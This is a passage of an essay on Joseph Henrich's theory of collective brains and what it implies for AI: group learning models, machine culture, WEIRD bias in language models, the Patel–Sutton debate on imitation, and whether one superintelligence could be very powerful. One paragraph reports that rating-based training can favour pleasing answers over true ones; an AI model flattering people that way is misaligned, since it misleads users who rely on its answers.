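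This is some evidence against Henrich's doubt that an AI would come up with an arrangement as unlikely as the nuclear family. Machines found a strategy that people almost never tried, and people adopted it, often understanding it well enough to explain it in writing. But the conditions were favourable. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or could not learn it, so Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty. The players could also see at once whose strategy earned more, while people in medieval Europe had no such measure for comparing family structures. In a simulation of the experiment, the machines' contribution was lost when learners copied somebody at random instead of the best performer.

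AI could also make human groups less inventive. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend Henrich's Tasmania model, in which α is the typical loss in copying and β is the spread of results. They assume that AI help reduces both. In their main example, it reduces α by 20% and β by 5% for people who use AI as an adviser and still do the work themselves, and reduces both by 50% for people who let AI do most of the work.

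Henrich's equation shows what follows. With α at eight times β, as in the earlier example, and a million learners, these reductions give the following results:

| Use of AI | Average shortfall from the best performer | Improvement per generation if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4β | 6.4β |
| As an adviser | 5.9β | 7.3β |
| As a substitute | 3.7β | 3.2β |

People who let AI do the work come closest to the best performer, so they outperform their neighbours and others imitate them. Once everyone has switched, hardly anyone produces the exceptional result that the next generation needs, and progress slows to half the rate it would have without AI. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the population that used AI as a substitute was ahead at first, but the one that used it as an adviser overtook it after 18 generations.

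When everyone could learn from everyone else, using AI as a substitute took over. But when the researchers divided 1,000 people into three groups and kept 85% of encounters within a group, the group that used AI as an adviser had time to pull ahead, and the others copied it. As in Derex and Boyd's experiment, some separation protected useful variety.

All this depends on the assumption that AI narrows the range of what people produce. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which AI use made people's writing and ideas more alike, but those studies measured single tasks or present-day trends rather than many rounds of learning. They also acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's original model directly, and that people who learn with AI might finish each round faster and reach a very high level before progress stalled.

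## Inherited knowledge or individual intelligence: language models and superintelligence

LLMs first learn from people, since developers train them to predict text that people wrote. Henrich and Patel never discussed at length whether this amounts to inheriting humanity's culture. Henrich only asked how developers would deal with a shortage of training data. Gwern, in *10 Questions for Joseph Henrich*, used ChatGPT to brainstorm questions for the interview, and one of the examples he gave it was "What happens when AIs ingest all human culture?" Patel did not ask Henrich this in those words. Henrich and fourteen other researchers gave a fuller view in a 2023 paper.

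### AI as part of human culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, argue that AI is changing the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once.

Their clearest example of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo, which had started by learning from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It played one move that, by its own estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and reached a superhuman level by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. Players copied some of its moves and also developed new ones that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before. In their later paper on machine discoveries, Brinkmann and colleagues caution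 that games are still a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems.

LLMs differ from AlphaGo Zero because they mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. They can still produce new ideas by combining existing ones from languages or disciplines that have little contact. Michael Muthukrishna, who has often worked with Henrich, expects more from such combinations. According to Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), he sees AI as a fourth system alongside genetic evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning, one that searches the whole record of human culture for patterns the other three would not find.

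AI also affects how knowledge is passed on, because people now learn from chatbots much as they learn from teachers. Chatbots could preserve knowledge that would otherwise disappear, including endangered languages. But they pass on the biases in their training text and work poorly in languages with little written material.

Selection works in both directions between people and machines. Recommendation algorithms influence what people see. People also rate chatbots' answers, and developers train the models to produce more of what the raters liked. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that training on these ratings can favour pleasing answers over true ones. They also describe "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-written text narrows a model's output to a few common types.

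Model collapse is relevant to Henrich's question about training data because it means developers cannot safely replace human text with unfiltered model output. The peer check in Zhuang's experiment suggests that careful filtering may solve much of the problem.

### Whose culture do language models inherit?

The text that LLMs learn from is an unrepresentative sample of human culture. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023), a study that Henrich co-wrote, put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT a thousand times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's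 answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70).

The researchers found a similar pattern in a test of reasoning style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish people. Atari and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people from WEIRD societies wrote most of the training text, but they did not test this by training models on different text.

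Those models are now long out of date, but Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found a similar bias in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He asked them for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of people from ten countries. On a five-point scale, their advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers would predict, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler possibility is that the models gave everyone much the same advice, which would be less individualist than Japan's survey score, the highest of the ten.

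The exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values of twenty models and found that changing the role, topic or language could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, though the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which models' answers to a values questionnaire hardly correlated with how the same models completed descriptions of situations.

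The bias matters for Patel's AI societies because a collective brain depends on diversity. If most members start from the same WEIRD assumptions, the societies will have less variety to draw on than the human record contains. However, a model's default answers may show less variety than it can produce. When Jeripity Venkata added the user's country to an English prompt, all three models gave less individualist advice.

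### Imitation before trial and error

Patel put Henrich's theory to another use in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards that follow. He considers LLMs a dead end because, in his view, they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and they have no goal that would make one action better than another. Patel replied that imitating people gives LLMs a reasonable starting point, so they will get some answers right and developers can train them further on that experience.

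Sutton did not accept that children learn by imitation. He sees infants waving their hands about and finding out what happens. Patel then brought up Henrich's example of the seal hunt. He said nobody can work out by reasoning alone how to find, kill and prepare a seal, so young hunters have to imitate their elders before they can make their own improvements. Sutton agreed, but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He would rather understand a squirrel, because he believes that would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

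They disagree more about what a theory of intelligence should explain than about how people learn. Imitation may well be a small addition to what all mammals can do, but if Henrich is right, it is a large part of why people make semiconductors and squirrels don't. Henrich's theory also depends on some trial and error to produce improvements worth copying.

For LLMs, the practical question is whether human text is a good place to start. Developers now usually train a model on text first, then have it attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and reinforce whatever led to success. This second stage works only if some attempts succeed. In Go, one player wins even when both move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. But a system that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

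Inherited knowledge is therefore most useful where success is rare, as in seal hunting, or where results take a long time to appear, as with cassava. Patel (2025) returned to the subject a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and argued that the way people pass on knowledge is closer to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning from scratch.

Sutton's best argument comes from the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of more computing power. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but in practice it has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into it. Go fits this pattern well. It is less clear that seal hunting would, because a learner cannot attempt a hunt millions of times in three days, as a program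 can with games of Go.

Sutton's point is stronger for skills that people have never written down. An LLM has only what somebody put into words, so it can't learn these skills by watching its elders, as a young hunter does. To improve on a Hadza bow, an AI would have to make bows and shoot them.

### Is a single superintelligence less likely?

Near the end of the conversation, Patel still expected a great deal from societies of AIs, but he suggested that Henrich's work made it less likely that a single superintelligence, a sort of "John von Neumann times 10", would be extremely powerful. Henrich said he thought that was right. He said people assume that humans achieved what they did through individual brain power, when it was really a network of minds "gnawing away at problems over long periods of time".

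Henrich made a similar point to the commentator Richard Hanania, who quotes him in *Understanding Western Exceptionalism* as saying that cumulative culture brings together many lucky coincidences and insights from across a large population. Hanania thought selection was the key to this process and that the usual story about AI left it out.

Henrich's reason is about human history, and he did not say how capable a single AI might become. He supported it with three examples at different points in the conversation with Patel.

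Henrich regards IQ as a set of skills that bring success in twentieth-century institutions. Average scores rose so much during the century that people in 1900 would score about 70 by modern standards. Herders in northern Namibia need other abilities, such as finding their way across open country. Henrich allowed that a society with a higher average IQ might do better science, but he expected a world with AI to reward skills other than those IQ tests measure.

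He may be right, but this does little to show that a very intelligent AI would lack power. Modern institutions run most of the world, and an AI would work in them. If the AI were far better than anyone at the skills they reward, it would matter little that those skills are useless to a herder.

The second example was Einstein, who belonged to a reading group of about five people called the Olympia Academy while he was a patent clerk. Henrich said historians have traced the main ideas behind special relativity to books the group read. Einstein also examined devices for synchronising trains as part of his job, so he had to think about how long signals take to travel. Henri Poincaré arrived at the same equation at about the same time but interpreted it less radically.

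Patel asked why Einstein was also the one who published on Brownian motion and two other subjects in 1905. Henrich agreed that Einstein was "obviously" special and said he did not deny genetic differences between individuals. He added that Einstein spent the second half of his career trying to prove quantum mechanics wrong.

The example shows that Einstein depended on ideas already circulating, but not that his ability was unimportant, because the other members of the group read the same books and did not come up with relativity. The example may also count against Patel's conclusion. If Einstein's advantage was that he had the right ideas together in one head, a single AI trained on most of the scientific literature would have that advantage in nearly every field.

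Henrich's third example was that human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, which he took to mean that "we've actually been getting dumber." He suggested that once societies grew large enough for people to specialise and trade, each person could manage with a smaller brain. Ants' brains also shrink when their colonies develop specialised castes.

Patel objected that the geneticist David Reich's laboratory had recently found selection for greater intelligence in Europe over the same period. Henrich replied that the researchers had used a genetic score for educational attainment, although nobody went to school 8,000 years ago. Such a score might partly reflect the ability to sit still. He added that he thought they had also used a genetic score for IQ. He put the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24, which weakens his own inference from smaller brains to lower intelligence.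 Anthropologists disagree about whether brains shrank in this period.

Even if they have, the implication for AI is modest. It would show that a society can become more capable while its members become less so. AI developers face a similar choice between running one large model or many smaller ones with a given amount of computing power, but they can also buy more computing power and do both.

### Ants and the moon

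Henrich had sent Patel a draft about collective brains which pointed out that ants have farming, livestock and a division of labour. Patel based his best objection on this. Ant colonies are large and have undergone natural selection for many millions of years, but he did not expect any amount of it to get them to the moon. Perhaps individual intelligence limits what a group can achieve.

Henrich answered that most human societies did not get to the moon either. He said those that did had first developed better standards for evidence and argument, which he also sees as products of cultural evolution. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, similarly argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

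Patel accepted this but said that no amount of cultural evolution would lead chimpanzees to the scientific method. "Right," Henrich said. "It needs some gene culture co-evolution." He meant that genes and culture change in response to each other, as in the simulation he had worked on with Muthukrishna.

This is a significant concession, because if culture can take a group very far only when its members have capable enough brains, individual ability limits what the group can learn. Human societies have achieved very different things with much the same brains, so Henrich can reasonably credit culture with those differences. But we can learn little from comparing them about what minds much better than human ones could do, alone or together.

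The argument still supports the narrower claim that a brilliant mind with no inherited knowledge would probably achieve little, as Franklin's men did in the Arctic. But nobody is planning to build such a mind. An LLM starts with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, and its owners can run as many copies of it as they can afford. The difference between one superintelligence and a society of them therefore depends largely on how one counts.

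The theory also does not imply that superhuman AI would be safe. Brinkmann and colleagues wrote that such AI could threaten humanity's existence, but noted that experts disagree about how great the risk is. They suggested that companies, states and other human groups already compete in a process of cultural selection, and that people might steer this process to help ensure their own survival.

### A test case from mathematics

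In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. A single AI agent produced almost all of these from a single prompt. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

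This is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress requires many minds working on a problem together for a long time. The model drew on inherited mathematics, but so did the human mathematicians who had left these problems open. Inherited knowledge alone therefore cannot explain why the model succeeded.

The system may have solved open problems because it reasons better or faster than people do. It may also know more, because no mathematician has read everything, and the answer to a problem in one field may depend on a technique from another. That would resemble Henrich's explanation of Einstein, except that a neural network combined the ideas. Some problems may also have stayed open because few people had tried them. The number of solutions is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed, but the first two are strengths of an individual system.

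The model still relied on human culture, because it used definitions, theorems and methods of proof that mathematicians had spent centuries developing. A good way to measure how much this mattered would be to train a similar model only on texts written before 1900 and see how much of twentieth-century mathematics it could discover.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to an AI working alone, because mathematicians write down most of what they know and can check a proof quickly. Neither is true of hunting seals or designing a marriage system, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that an AI could do those alone.

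People also chose the problems, as Henrich expected. But listing 4,000 known problems is a small task compared with solving hundreds of them, and mathematicians already had many to choose from. Choosing problems would matter more if AIs ran out of known ones and proved poor at finding new questions that mathematicians thought worth asking.
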